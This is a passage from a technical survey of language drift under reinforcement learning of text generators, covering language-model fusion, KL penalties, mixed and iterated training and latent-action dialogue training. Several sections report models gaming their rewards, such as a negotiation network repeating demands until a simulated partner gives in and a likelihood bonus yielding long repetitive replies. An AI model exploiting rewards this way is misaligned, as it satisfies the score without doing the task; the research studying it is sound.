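| field | 0.6 | × 0.75 | **−0.80** | −0.54 | −0.29 |
| road | 0.02 | × 15 | −1.20 | **0.75** | 2.71 |
| roads | 0.0001 | × 30 | −5.81 | −1.20 | **3.40** |

When the decoder's implicit language model has its full influence, the decoder chooses a generic word. Halving that influence gives the right word, but removing it entirely produces ungrammatical text such as "a giraffe standing in a roads".

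Li and colleagues saw both ends of this range in chatbots. A network trained on film subtitles ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert" as a reply to "what is your name?". When they subtracted the habit term, the replies became more specific but sometimes ungrammatical, even though they had expected a $\lambda$ below 1 to prevent that. The errors tended to come late in the sentence, so they applied the subtraction only to the first few words. On Twitter conversations, this raised BLEU from 4.31 to 4.86 and the share of distinct word pairs from 10.7% to 17.5%. They changed only how the network chose its replies, not its weights, so the replies went from dull to ungrammatical without the network unlearning anything.

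The same account could therefore explain both failures, with the decoder giving too much weight to its implicit language model in one and too little in the other. It is harder to establish whether that explanation is correct for either failure in a given network.

Dull replies may also occur because "I don't know" fits almost any question, whereas the probability of giving a name is split between Robert, John and every other name. "I don't know" could therefore be the most likely single reply even if the network uses its input perfectly well. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey, likewise attributes dull replies to the training objective, which accepts only one next word as correct when many would be acceptable.

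When a user asked whether a hotel booking had gone through, Mehri and colleagues' baseline replied "you are welcome . have a great day !". From replies like this, they inferred that the baseline's implicit language model was dominating its output. In another of their examples, a user named the destination for a taxi, and the baseline replied with a farewell. Their own network did the same, even though it has an explicit language model. Only the version with reinforcement learning booked the taxi.

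The broken replies alone also don't show whether the decoder lost its old habits or learned new ones. In the translation game of Lee and colleagues, training on the task reward made small grammatical words less frequent, which is consistent with lost habits. Across a set of test sentences from talks, the messages used slightly more of the vocabulary than before (4,933 different tokens against 4,657) but fewer different tokens per sentence (13.6 against 17.9). The repetition could mean that the decoder had lost the habits that normally stop it from writing "table" twice, but it could equally mean that the decoder had learned to follow "table" with "table". In the second case, the implicit language model would still be strong, but it would no longer be a model of English.

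### Supplying a language model from outside

If the problem lies in the word patterns a decoder learns, one remedy is to give it a separate language model so that it doesn't have to learn its own. By 2017, speech and translation researchers had developed three ways to do this, mainly because plain text is far more plentiful than transcribed speech or translated sentences.

Shallow fusion combines the two networks only when they generate text. It searches for the output $y$ that maximises

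$$\log p(y\mid x)+\gamma\log p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

where $x$ is the input, $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the separate language model and $\gamma$ sets its influence. The decoder has already learned its own habits, so the sum counts habit twice.

Deep fusion trains the decoder and the language model separately, then joins their hidden states, the numbers each network carries from one word to the next. A gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the language model's state gets through at each step. According to *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015), deep fusion began with work by Gülçehre and colleagues on translation. *Language model integration based on memory control* (2018) describes a version that freezes both networks and trains only the connection. By the time the networks are joined, however, the decoder has already used capacity on an implicit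 language model, and it keeps that model's biases. Sriram and colleagues give the example of a decoder trained on legal documents that still favours legal phrasing after someone attaches a medical language model.

Sriram and colleagues' own method, cold fusion, has the frozen language model in place from the start of the decoder's training:

$$g_t=\sigma(W[s_t;\,l_t]+b),\qquad s'_t=[s_t;\;g_t\circ l_t]$$

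Here $s_t$ is the decoder's state at step $t$, and $l_t$ is a processed form of the language model's scores for the next token. The square brackets join two lists of numbers, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The gate $g_t$ has a separate value for each entry and depends on both networks, so the decoder can rely more on the language model when, for example, the audio is noisy. Further layers turn $s'_t$ into probabilities for the next token. The decoder can rely on the language model for common word sequences and learn only what the input adds. The drawback, according to *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition* (2018), is that training has to start again when the models change, which takes a lot of computation if they change often.

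Sriram and colleagues tested this by shrinking the decoder. The table gives the share of words the recogniser got wrong.

| Decoder units | Without a language model | With cold fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33.98% | 17.42% |
| 128 | 24.35% | 15.15% |
| 256 | 18.74% | 13.19% |
| 960 | 14.68% | 11.52% |

A 64-unit decoder with cold fusion beat a 256-unit decoder without a language model. This supports the claim that a small decoder uses much of its capacity to learn which words tend to follow others. Part of the gain must come from the added language model, which was large and trained on about 25 million words. But at 960 units, deep fusion with the same language model got an error rate no lower than 13.54%, so training the decoder alongside the language model also mattered.

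None of this involved a task reward. Mehri and colleagues adopted cold fusion for their dialogue network, hoping that an explicit language model, unlike an implicit one, would remain intact during reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the internal language model

Speech researchers have measured the decoder's implicit language model, which dialogue researchers only inferred. Meng and colleagues needed an estimate of it to correct the double counting in shallow fusion. An exact calculation would require averaging over every possible recording, which is impossible, so they replaced the audio signal with zeros and had the decoder predict each word from the previous words alone.

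Meng and colleagues measured the internal language models of two recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech. The first was a transducer, in which a separate component processes the previous words before a further layer combines them with the audio. Its internal language model had a perplexity of 99.4. The second was an encoder–decoder with attention, a mechanism that selects the relevant parts of the input at each step, and its internal language model had a perplexity of 796.7. A separate language model trained on the same transcripts reached 30.1, while random guessing would give about 4,000. Both decoders had therefore learned word patterns, but the attention decoder was a poor language model without its input. The researchers concluded that it depends on the encoder even to model language.

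Subtracting an estimate of the decoder's implicit language model improved speech recognition. On audiobook recordings, the transducer's word error rate was 8.97% alone, 7.53% with shallow fusion, and 6.36% with both shallow fusion and the subtraction. The improvement indicates that the estimate is at least partly accurate, though *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) notes that it can be inaccurate when the speech differs from the training data.

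During ordinary supervised training of the recognisers on human transcripts, the perplexity of both internal language models fell and then rose. By this measure, a decoder can get worse at predicting words on its own without any reinforcement learning, perhaps only because it has come to depend more on its input. A rise in internal perplexity after reward training would therefore not be enough to explain broken text.

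### Testing the un-learning hypothesis

If reinforcement learning strengthens the policy, the input should influence each word more after training. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured this influence in English–French translation. Its method works backwards through the network from each predicted word and divides the credit for that word between the source sentence and the words already written, so that the two shares add up to 1.

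The study compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, which makes a translation more likely the higher it scores on a sentence-level measure such as BLEU. To test whether learned word patterns could override the source, the researchers had each network continue a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. The ordinary network's use of the source dropped sharply, even after a single unrelated word, much as the captioning decoder is said to ignore the picture once it has written "giraffe". The network with minimum risk training relied on the source the most.

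This result supports the claim that sequence-level rewards strengthen the policy. It doesn't show whether the network un-learned anything, because a larger share for the source means a smaller share for the previous words, even if the network knows French word order as well as before. The researchers instead attribute the result to minimum risk training, which trains a network on its own output. Unlike a task reward, a BLEU reward also protects the wording.

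The other half of the hypothesis predicts that the internal language model gets worse. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this in *On the Relation between Internal Language Model and Sequence Discriminative Training*. They took a transducer trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and trained it further to reduce the expected number of edits between its output and the human transcript. The internal language model's perplexity, measured with the audio signal set to zero, was 23 both before and after this further training.

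Yet the recogniser behaved as if its internal language model had weakened. Before the extra training, subtracting that model cut the word error rate on the harder test recordings from 4.9% to 4.3%. Afterwards, the rate was 4.3% without the subtraction and 4.2% with it. Yang and colleagues then combined parts of the old and new networks. The new encoder with the old decoder components gave 4.4%, and the old encoder with the new decoder components gave 4.6%. The change was spread over the whole network, so a measurement that switches off the encoder could miss much of it.

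The likely reason for the weakening is that a separate, fixed language model took part in the extra training. For a related training method, Yang and colleagues derived the ideal result. In its simplest form, with both models at full weight, it is

$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{LM}}(y)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of human transcripts and $p^*$ is what the recogniser should learn. Apart from a constant, this is the input term of the decomposition. The recogniser gives up its own habits because the language model beside it supplies them. That is the division of labour cold fusion aims for, and it leaves the combined output fluent. Under a task reward alone, nothing would replace the habits that a decoder gave up. Yang and colleagues' reward also measured agreement with human transcripts, so their unchanged perplexity doesn't rule out un-learning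 when the reward ignores wording.

The hypothesis also predicts that a language model outside the trained weights will preserve grammar. Training with Mehri and colleagues' frozen modules, or with the language-model reward in Lee and colleagues' game, worked better than training without them. But these results are a weak test of the mechanism, because an outside language model should keep the wording stable whether the decoder has forgotten its earlier patterns, learned new ones or drifted at random.

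Ordinary perplexity also cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on both the habit and input terms. A more direct test would average a dialogue network's predictions over many unrelated conversations, before and after reinforcement learning. If the network had un-learned its language model, it would predict human word order less well without strongly favoring any other order. If it had learned new habits, it would assign high probability to one placeholder following another, whatever the conversation. The dialogue papers that proposed or adopted the un-learning explanation do not report this measurement.

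## Penalties and mixed training that hold the wording in place

The usual remedies for broken wording add a training signal to correct it, which a task reward lacks, and leave every weight trainable. They are fairly easy to add, so separating or freezing parts of the network is worth the extra work only if it gives better results.

### Imitation between reward updates

One remedy is to keep imitating people, as Lewis and colleagues did between reward updates. Other researchers combine imitation and reward in every update, under the name supervised self-play:

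$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

Training minimises a loss $L$ with two terms. The first falls as the task score rises, the second is the negative log-probability of human text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Increasing $\alpha$ has much the same effect as making imitation updates more frequent.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried three values of $\alpha$ in the French–English–German game. Their set-up was close to Lee and colleagues', but they replaced the policy gradient with an approximation that passes the partner's translation error directly back to the network writing the English.

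In the table, "surprise" is the average negative log-probability of the messages under a separate language model, so lower values mean more plausible English. "Picture found" is how often an image-matching model picks the right picture out of 20 using only the message.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Surprise | Picture found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
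| Writing network fixed | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task only, capped length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Mixed, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

With $\alpha=0.1$ the English still drifts badly. With $\alpha=5$ it stays stable, but the German score falls by almost three points. The middle value avoids both problems. It also scores more than five points higher in German than freezing the writing network, with no loss of English. Capping the length recovers much of the English BLEU but barely lowers the surprise, so it mostly just cuts off the repeated endings.

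These figures come from the point in each run where German BLEU was highest, so they can miss a later collapse. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the mixed-training network's English suddenly and reproducibly deteriorated after about 150,000 updates. A larger $\alpha$ only postponed the collapse and lowered the task score.

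Lu and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses during training. At first the gradients were roughly perpendicular, so neither loss interfered much with the other, but they began to point in opposite directions just as the English collapsed. The human text came from talks while the game used captions, and the researchers suspect that this mismatch caused the conflict, though their evidence is only correlational. If they are right, mixed training needs human text that resembles the task, which is often the scarcest kind.

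### The KL penalty

The other common remedy keeps a copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning, the reference model. Training then deducts from the reward as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For a given prompt, $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability of the reply $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the reference model's. The divergence is zero if the two models agree on every reply and positive otherwise. Training maximises

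$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the task reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible $\pi$, start from a guess:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective leaves

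$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum, as guessed. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

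Suppose that the reference model gives a fluent reply a probability of $10^{-2}$ and a garbled one $10^{-9}$. After ideal training, their ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{garbled})}{\pi^*(\text{fluent})}=10^{-7}\,e^{(r_{\text{garbled}}-r_{\text{fluent}})/\beta}$$

If both replies complete the booking, they earn the same reward, so the exponential is 1 and the fluent reply stays ten million times as probable as the other. This holds for any positive $\beta$. Without the penalty, every mixture of the two replies earns the same reward, so maximizing reward does not favor the fluent one.

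The garbled reply becomes more likely than the fluent one only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta\ln 10^7$, about $16\beta$. A large $\beta$ therefore helps protect the wording, but it also holds back useful behaviour that the reference model rarely shows. The table's last column assumes that the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts and that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

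| β | Extra reward the garbled reply needs | Success rate after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | over 99.9% |

At $\beta=0.1$ the garbled reply can never beat the fluent one, because no reply can earn a reward above 1, but the model hardly learns the task either. Halving $\beta$ lets it learn, but a garbled reply can then win if it nearly always succeeds and the fluent one nearly always fails. However, the formula describes perfect training. Real updates are noisy, and the noise can easily swamp the correction from a very small $\beta$.

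The penalty also gives more precise feedback on individual tokens than a task reward does. The logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ is a sum over tokens, so training can penalize each token for its own departure from the reference. In a message ending "table table table", most of the penalty comes from the repeats.

Mixed training measures a similar distance in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues note that imitation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, where $q$ is the distribution of human text. Suppose the reference matches human usage, and the trained model writes the garbled reply 10% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference. Every human reply loses a tenth of its probability, so the imitation loss rises by only $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11. The KL penalty, before multiplying by $\beta$, is about 1.75, because it is an average over what the model writes and the garbled reply is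 now a hundred million times more probable than under the reference. Imitation therefore keeps human sentences probable but penalises other output less than the KL penalty does.

### From melodies to language models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the penalty to sequence generators in *Sequence Tutor*, but for melodies and molecules rather than text. A recurrent network with 100 cells learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following rules of composition. When trained on the rules alone, the network drifted until its notes had a typical probability of 0.026 under the original network, about what random choice among the 38 options would give. All the versions that also took the original network's probabilities into account stayed above that level through three million steps.

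The original network was itself flawed, since 63% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. Jaques and colleagues almost eliminated these runs, but they needed an explicit deduction of 100 for every excessive repeat. A KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults along with the rest of its behaviour. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that, near the optimum, a model with a KL penalty must give up some of its penalised reward to make bad outputs rarer.

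In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments the researchers adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a similar method but still discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger values tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward. At a divergence of 20, a typical output is about 500 million times as probable as under the reference model.

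Korbak, Perez and Buckley list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks in which training without the penalty had made text less fluent or less varied. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) compared training with and without the penalty on GPT-2 small (117 million weights), rewarding texts for features such as containing the word "amazing". Without the penalty, the model soon met the requirement, but its texts were repetitive and resembled one another. The penalty limited the drift, but variety still fell and training was very unstable. In theory, all texts that contain "amazing" should keep their relative probabilities, so the loss of variety suggests that training in practice stops well short of this ideal.

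Stopping training early might work as well as an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that when Gao and colleagues compared models at the same distance from the reference, the penalty raised the score that training optimised but not the true quality that the score was supposed to measure.

### What recent recipes do with the penalty

Researchers who train on checkable answers now often weaken the penalty or leave it out. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 where a program can verify the answer, and uses no penalty in its main runs on other questions. If that value of $\beta$ is taken at face value, the garbled reply in the example would overtake the fluent one with a success rate only 1.6 percentage points higher.

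*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) proposes training a model to reason in Greek or English without a KL penalty, but reports no results. It cites an earlier small model that stopped using the requested language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for using the right language fixed this without lowering accuracy. Such a reward can replace the KL penalty, but only for a fault the researchers already know about.

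Subtler changes are easy to miss. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO and a deduction for length. Without a KL penalty, the model omitted the word "that" more than 98% of the time where it was optional, at every strength of the deduction, whereas people choose according to context. Both forms solved the task, so measuring accuracy did not reveal the change.

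Directly rewarding text that is probable under the reference model can make the output worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a bonus to the instruction-following reward, based on the average log-probability per token. The average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 71% to 18%. Repeated text is very predictable, so longer, more repetitive replies received a larger bonus.

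The KL penalty discourages the tuned model from always writing the single most predictable reply because it counts that model's own log-probability as well as the reference's. A model that always writes one reply is far from the reference, which spreads its probability over many replies.

This works only if the reference model is suitable. When Lu and colleagues penalised distance from a language model of captions in the translation game, both the German and the English came out worse than with no penalty. That language model never saw the French sentence, so it spread its probability over all sorts of captions, and matching it probably pulled the messages away from the French meaning. Removing the part of the penalty that encourages variety, which leaves a plain language-model reward, improved both scores, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning.

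A language-model score protects form better than meaning. For example, Lee and colleagues' network called a child a "punk". The original generator is a better reference because it takes the input into account and would rarely write "punk" for a French caption about a child. But it gives little protection against an ordinary phrase used misleadingly. If Lewis and colleagues' imitation-trained negotiator opened 5% of its messages with "Deal", a network that always did so would receive a penalty of about $3\beta$, compared with the $16\beta$ that discourages the garbled reply.

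### Seeded iterated learning

The best result in the translation game came from a method that uses neither human text nor a penalty after the start. Lu and colleagues based it on a theory of how languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the last. One round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current writing network, called the student, together with its partner. The copy of the student is the teacher.
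2. Train the teacher and its partner on the task alone for 4,000 updates.
3. Have the teacher write English messages for a set of French captions, always choosing the most probable word.
4. Train the student to imitate these messages for only 200 updates.
5. Train the student's partner for 300 updates to translate the student's messages, while the student stays fixed.
6. Begin the next round with this student.

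The imitation stage is limited to 200 updates so that the student would pick up the teacher's regular patterns but miss its oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more plausible than its teacher's. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English deteriorated quickly while the task score kept rising.

A toy game with an artificial language further supported the theory. In it, the student copied the teacher's full probabilities instead of just its chosen words, which passes on more of the teacher's quirks. Long imitation then lowered the language score, as predicted.

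Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 points without lowering English BLEU. The messages also became more plausible, with surprise falling from 2.49 to 2.15, but they did not identify the right picture more often. The network still had trouble with rare words, describing a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad".

Human judgements were less clear than the automatic scores. Twenty-two people compared pairs of captions and clearly preferred those from seeded iterated learning to those from task training alone. They chose the seeded iterated learning captions over the original network's 60% of the time when they could see the French and 41% of the time when they could not, but neither difference was statistically significant.

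Because the student imitates only a teacher, it also assigns lower probability to human captions than a network with mixed training does, even though its own sentences look normal. In their follow-up, Lu and colleagues therefore added the imitation loss on human text to the teacher's training in step 2. The student still imitates only the teacher, so its training never combines two conflicting gradients.

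This supervised version reached a similar German score and the highest English BLEU of the methods compared, and it avoided the late collapse. It also predicted human captions better than the original version, though not as well as mixed training. Mixing human text into the student's training data instead made training unstable and very sensitive to the mixing proportions. Neither paper tested the method on a large pretrained model or a real dialogue task.

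### One listener, several tasks

The methods so far use something outside the task to hold the wording in place. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) showed that the choice of tasks can also help keep meanings stable.

They began with a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the message literally means. The pair also wins if both get it wrong, so training on wins moves the two values according to

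$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_I-\tfrac12$$

Adding the equations shows that $\theta_I+\theta_E-1$ grows in proportion to itself, so it keeps the sign it started with. If the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor at 0.2, the sum is below 1, so both fall to zero and the pair wins every game while using "red" to mean blue.

Suppose a second task reverses the colours and has its own instructor but shares the executor. The executor's value then changes in proportion to $\theta_{I1}-\theta_{I2}$, where the subscripts number the instructors. If the instructors start out identical, that difference is zero and the executor's value doesn't change at first. Because the executor mostly takes words literally, each instructor learns to send the message that names the button its task requires. The instructors' values move apart, and the executor then gains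 from being more literal. Jacob and colleagues proved that meanings can't flip in this game as long as the executor's value starts above one half.

The next experiment tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor network sends commands such as "attack with dragon" and an executor network controls the units. The instructor could choose only among the 500 most common human commands, so the commands stayed grammatical and only their meaning could drift. Agents trained by imitation alone won 30.3% of games. Reinforcement learning on the original rules raised this to 65.7%, and training on three versions of the rules with a shared executor raised it to 76.5%.

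To test whether the commands kept their ordinary meaning, the researchers paired each executor with the original imitation-trained instructor. The single-task executor won 48.4% of games, and the multitask executor, trained on three tasks, won 60.7%. They also measured how often each executor built a different unit from the one in the command. The error probabilities, summed over unit types, were 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. The single-task executor often treated "swordman" as "spearman", probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in the game.

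So about two thirds of the drift remained. Multitasking also lowered the win rate in one of the four rule sets, from 82.2% to 79.4%. Because the commands came from a fixed list, the experiment doesn't show whether training on several tasks would stop a decoder from writing broken sentences.

### Rewards for key words

The remaining approach changes which words get credit. *KRLS* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GODEL-base, a pretrained dialogue model with about 220 million weights, on MultiWOZ. The method alternates imitation with an unusual form of reinforcement learning. At each position in the human reply, the model samples one next word given the human words before it, so a repeated word can't lead to more repetition during training.

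Each sampled word gets its own reward. If the word matches the one the human wrote, the reward is 1. If it doesn't match and the human wrote a key item there, such as the placeholder for a phone number, the reward is −1. For any other wrong word, the reward is the probability that a separate network trained by imitation gives it, so a reasonable synonym scores higher than nonsense. The researchers also multiply the rewards at key positions by a factor. A placeholder gets the full reward only where a person wrote it, so the generator is no longer pushed to put one in every position.

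The table shows the results on whole replies, including a version without the imitation updates.

| Training | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.0 | 77.4 | 18.9 | 100.6 |
| KRLS, after initial imitation training | 89.2 | 80.3 | 19.0 | 103.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 84.2 | 72.2 | 17.5 | 95.7 |

Without imitation updates, BLEU stayed at 17.5 for Yu and colleagues' model, whereas it fell to 1.4 for Zhao and colleagues' word-level network. The comparison is loose because Yu and colleagues started from a much larger pretrained model. Their reward also compares every word with a human reply, so it isn't a pure task reward.

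A higher Success rate is weak evidence here because the method directly trains the placeholders that the rate counts. Human raters preferred the KRLS replies overall, 59.3% to 29.3%. They favored the other replies on fluency, 48.0% to 34.7%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The human reply that keeps the wording stable also limits what the model can learn. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can hardly discover replies very different from those in the data, so it may never do much better than the clerks it learned from. The model also treats each turn separately and can't learn a plan whose benefit comes several turns later.

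## Choosing a hidden action while the decoder stays fixed

Word-level training uses the same weights to decide what to say and to put it into words, so a reward for a good decision also changes the wording. Zhao and colleagues separated these two steps in Latent Action Reinforcement Learning. An encoder reads the conversation and chooses a latent action, a learned code for what the reply should convey. A decoder writes the reply from that code. Reinforcement learning then changes how the encoder chooses codes but doesn't change the decoder.

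Let $c$ be the conversation so far, $z$ the code and $y$ the reply. The probability of choosing a particular code and then writing $y$ from it is $p(z\mid c)\,p(y\mid z)$, and adding this up over all codes gives the probability of the reply:

$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(y\mid z)$$

The second factor doesn't contain $c$, so the decoder gets information about the conversation only through the code. The code has to contain everything about the conversation that the reply depends on.

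### Two kinds of code

A categorical code consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows $20^{10}$ combinations, about ten trillion. Nobody assigns meanings to the values, but each one has its own learned vector. The decoder can add up the ten selected vectors, but that may blur a long reply that recommends a restaurant, gives the address and offers to book a table. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried attention, which lets the decoder reweight the ten vectors at every word. Attention worked better on MultiWOZ, while addition was good enough for the short messages in the bargaining game.

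A Gaussian code is a list of 200 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the encoder sets. The list becomes the decoder's starting state.

### Learning the codes

The encoder and decoder first learn from human dialogues, which contain replies but no codes. The standard objective for this situation is the evidence lower bound. It adds a helper network $q$ that sees the human reply as well as the conversation:

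$$L_{\text{full}}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid c,y)}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid c,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid c)\big)$$

Training maximises this quantity. The first term favours codes that let the decoder reconstruct the human reply. The second pulls the helper's codes towards those the encoder would choose without seeing the reply.

The weakness is that the decoder is trained only on the helper's codes but later receives the encoder's. If the two differ, it has to generate text from codes unlike those it was trained on. Before any reinforcement learning, a Gaussian network trained this way had a perplexity of 712.3 on MultiWOZ and about 110,000 on the bargaining game.

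Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a "lite" objective, which drops the helper:

$$L_{\text{lite}}=\mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid c)}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Now the decoder trains on the same kind of code it will receive later. The prior $p(z)$ is fixed, and is uniform over 20 values for a categorical code or a standard normal distribution for a Gaussian one. With this objective, the Gaussian network's perplexity was 4.06 on MultiWOZ and 5.35 on the bargaining game.

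The second term mattered even though its weight $\beta$ was only 0.01. Without it, the encoder's distribution over codes became so narrow that reinforcement learning had few alternatives to try. In the bargaining game, removing the term lowered the best reward from 7.27 to 4.23 with categorical codes and from 6.67 to 4.83 with Gaussian codes. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the network samples, a limit that Choshen and colleagues described for words.

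### The policy gradient on codes

In the second stage, the code is the action:

$$\nabla J(\theta_e)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\,\nabla_{\theta_e}\log p_{\theta_e}(z_t\mid c_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ counts the system's turns, $T$ is the total number of turns, $R_t$ is the discounted reward minus a baseline, and $\theta_e$ is the encoder's weights. Seven replies of 15 words each involve 105 decisions if the system chooses word by word, but only seven if it chooses one hidden action per reply, so it is easier to work out which decisions earned the reward.

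The decoder's weights do not appear in the formula, so the decoder is now part of the environment, like the simulated partner in the bargaining game. If a successful reply contains a stutter, the update makes the code that produced it more likely in similar conversations, but it doesn't add stutters to the text the decoder writes from other codes.

### Results on both collections

On MultiWOZ, Zhao and colleagues compared the best network of each kind. Neither made any imitation updates during reinforcement learning (RL).

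| Network | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before RL | 3.98 | 18.9 | 71.33% | 60.96% |
| Word-level, after RL | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5% | 79.07% |
| Latent actions, before RL | 4.05 | 19.1 | 67.98% | 57.36% |
| Latent actions, after RL | 5.22 | 12.8 | 82.78% | 79.2% |

The two methods ended with nearly the same Success rate, but only the latent-action network still wrote English. When the traveller named a day and an arrival time, the network gave one train's departure and arrival details and offered to book it. Adding one imitation update for every 100 reward updates to word-level training improved the wording but limited the reward.

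In the bargaining game, the word-level network received one imitation update for every four reward updates, while the latent-action network received no imitation updates. The last column shows the number of different replies each network used across 200 test games.

| Network | Perplexity | Reward | Deals reached | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before RL | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
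| Word-level, after RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, before RL | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent actions, after RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level network earned slightly more with only five sentences. In one game it wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times, until the simulated partner gave in and the network got all 10 points.

Zhao and colleagues take the 202 replies as a sign that the latent-action network found real strategies instead of a loophole in the partner, but their examples are less clear. In one, the network still uses the old loophole with better phrasing. It asks for the hat and the balls, the partner refuses, and the partner agrees when the network asks for the same items in different words. These games were all against the simulated partner, so they don't show whether people would have accepted such demands.

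### Reward within a perplexity budget

Final scores depend on when training stops, and a word-level network might have been both successful and readable at some earlier point. The language constrained reward curve therefore shows the best reward that any saved version reached under each perplexity limit. A good method's curve rises steeply at low perplexity. On MultiWOZ, a limit of 6 includes the fully trained latent-action network, which reached 79.2% Success, but excludes the fully trained word-level one. In both collections, word-level training could raise the reward only with a much larger increase in perplexity.

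The curve is a fairer comparison than the last saved version of each network, but it shares a limitation with perplexity, which is measured on human replies and not on what the network writes. Suppose a latent-action network starts choosing codes that produce nonsense half the time and otherwise behaves as before. The probability of each human reply halves, which for a 15-word reply multiplies perplexity by $2^{1/15}$, about 1.05, so a perplexity of 4.05 becomes 4.24. A network could therefore write nonsense in half its replies while its position on the curve hardly changed. BLEU would fall sharply, which makes the drop from 19.1 to 12.8 more worrying than the small rise in perplexity.

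### Two changes at once

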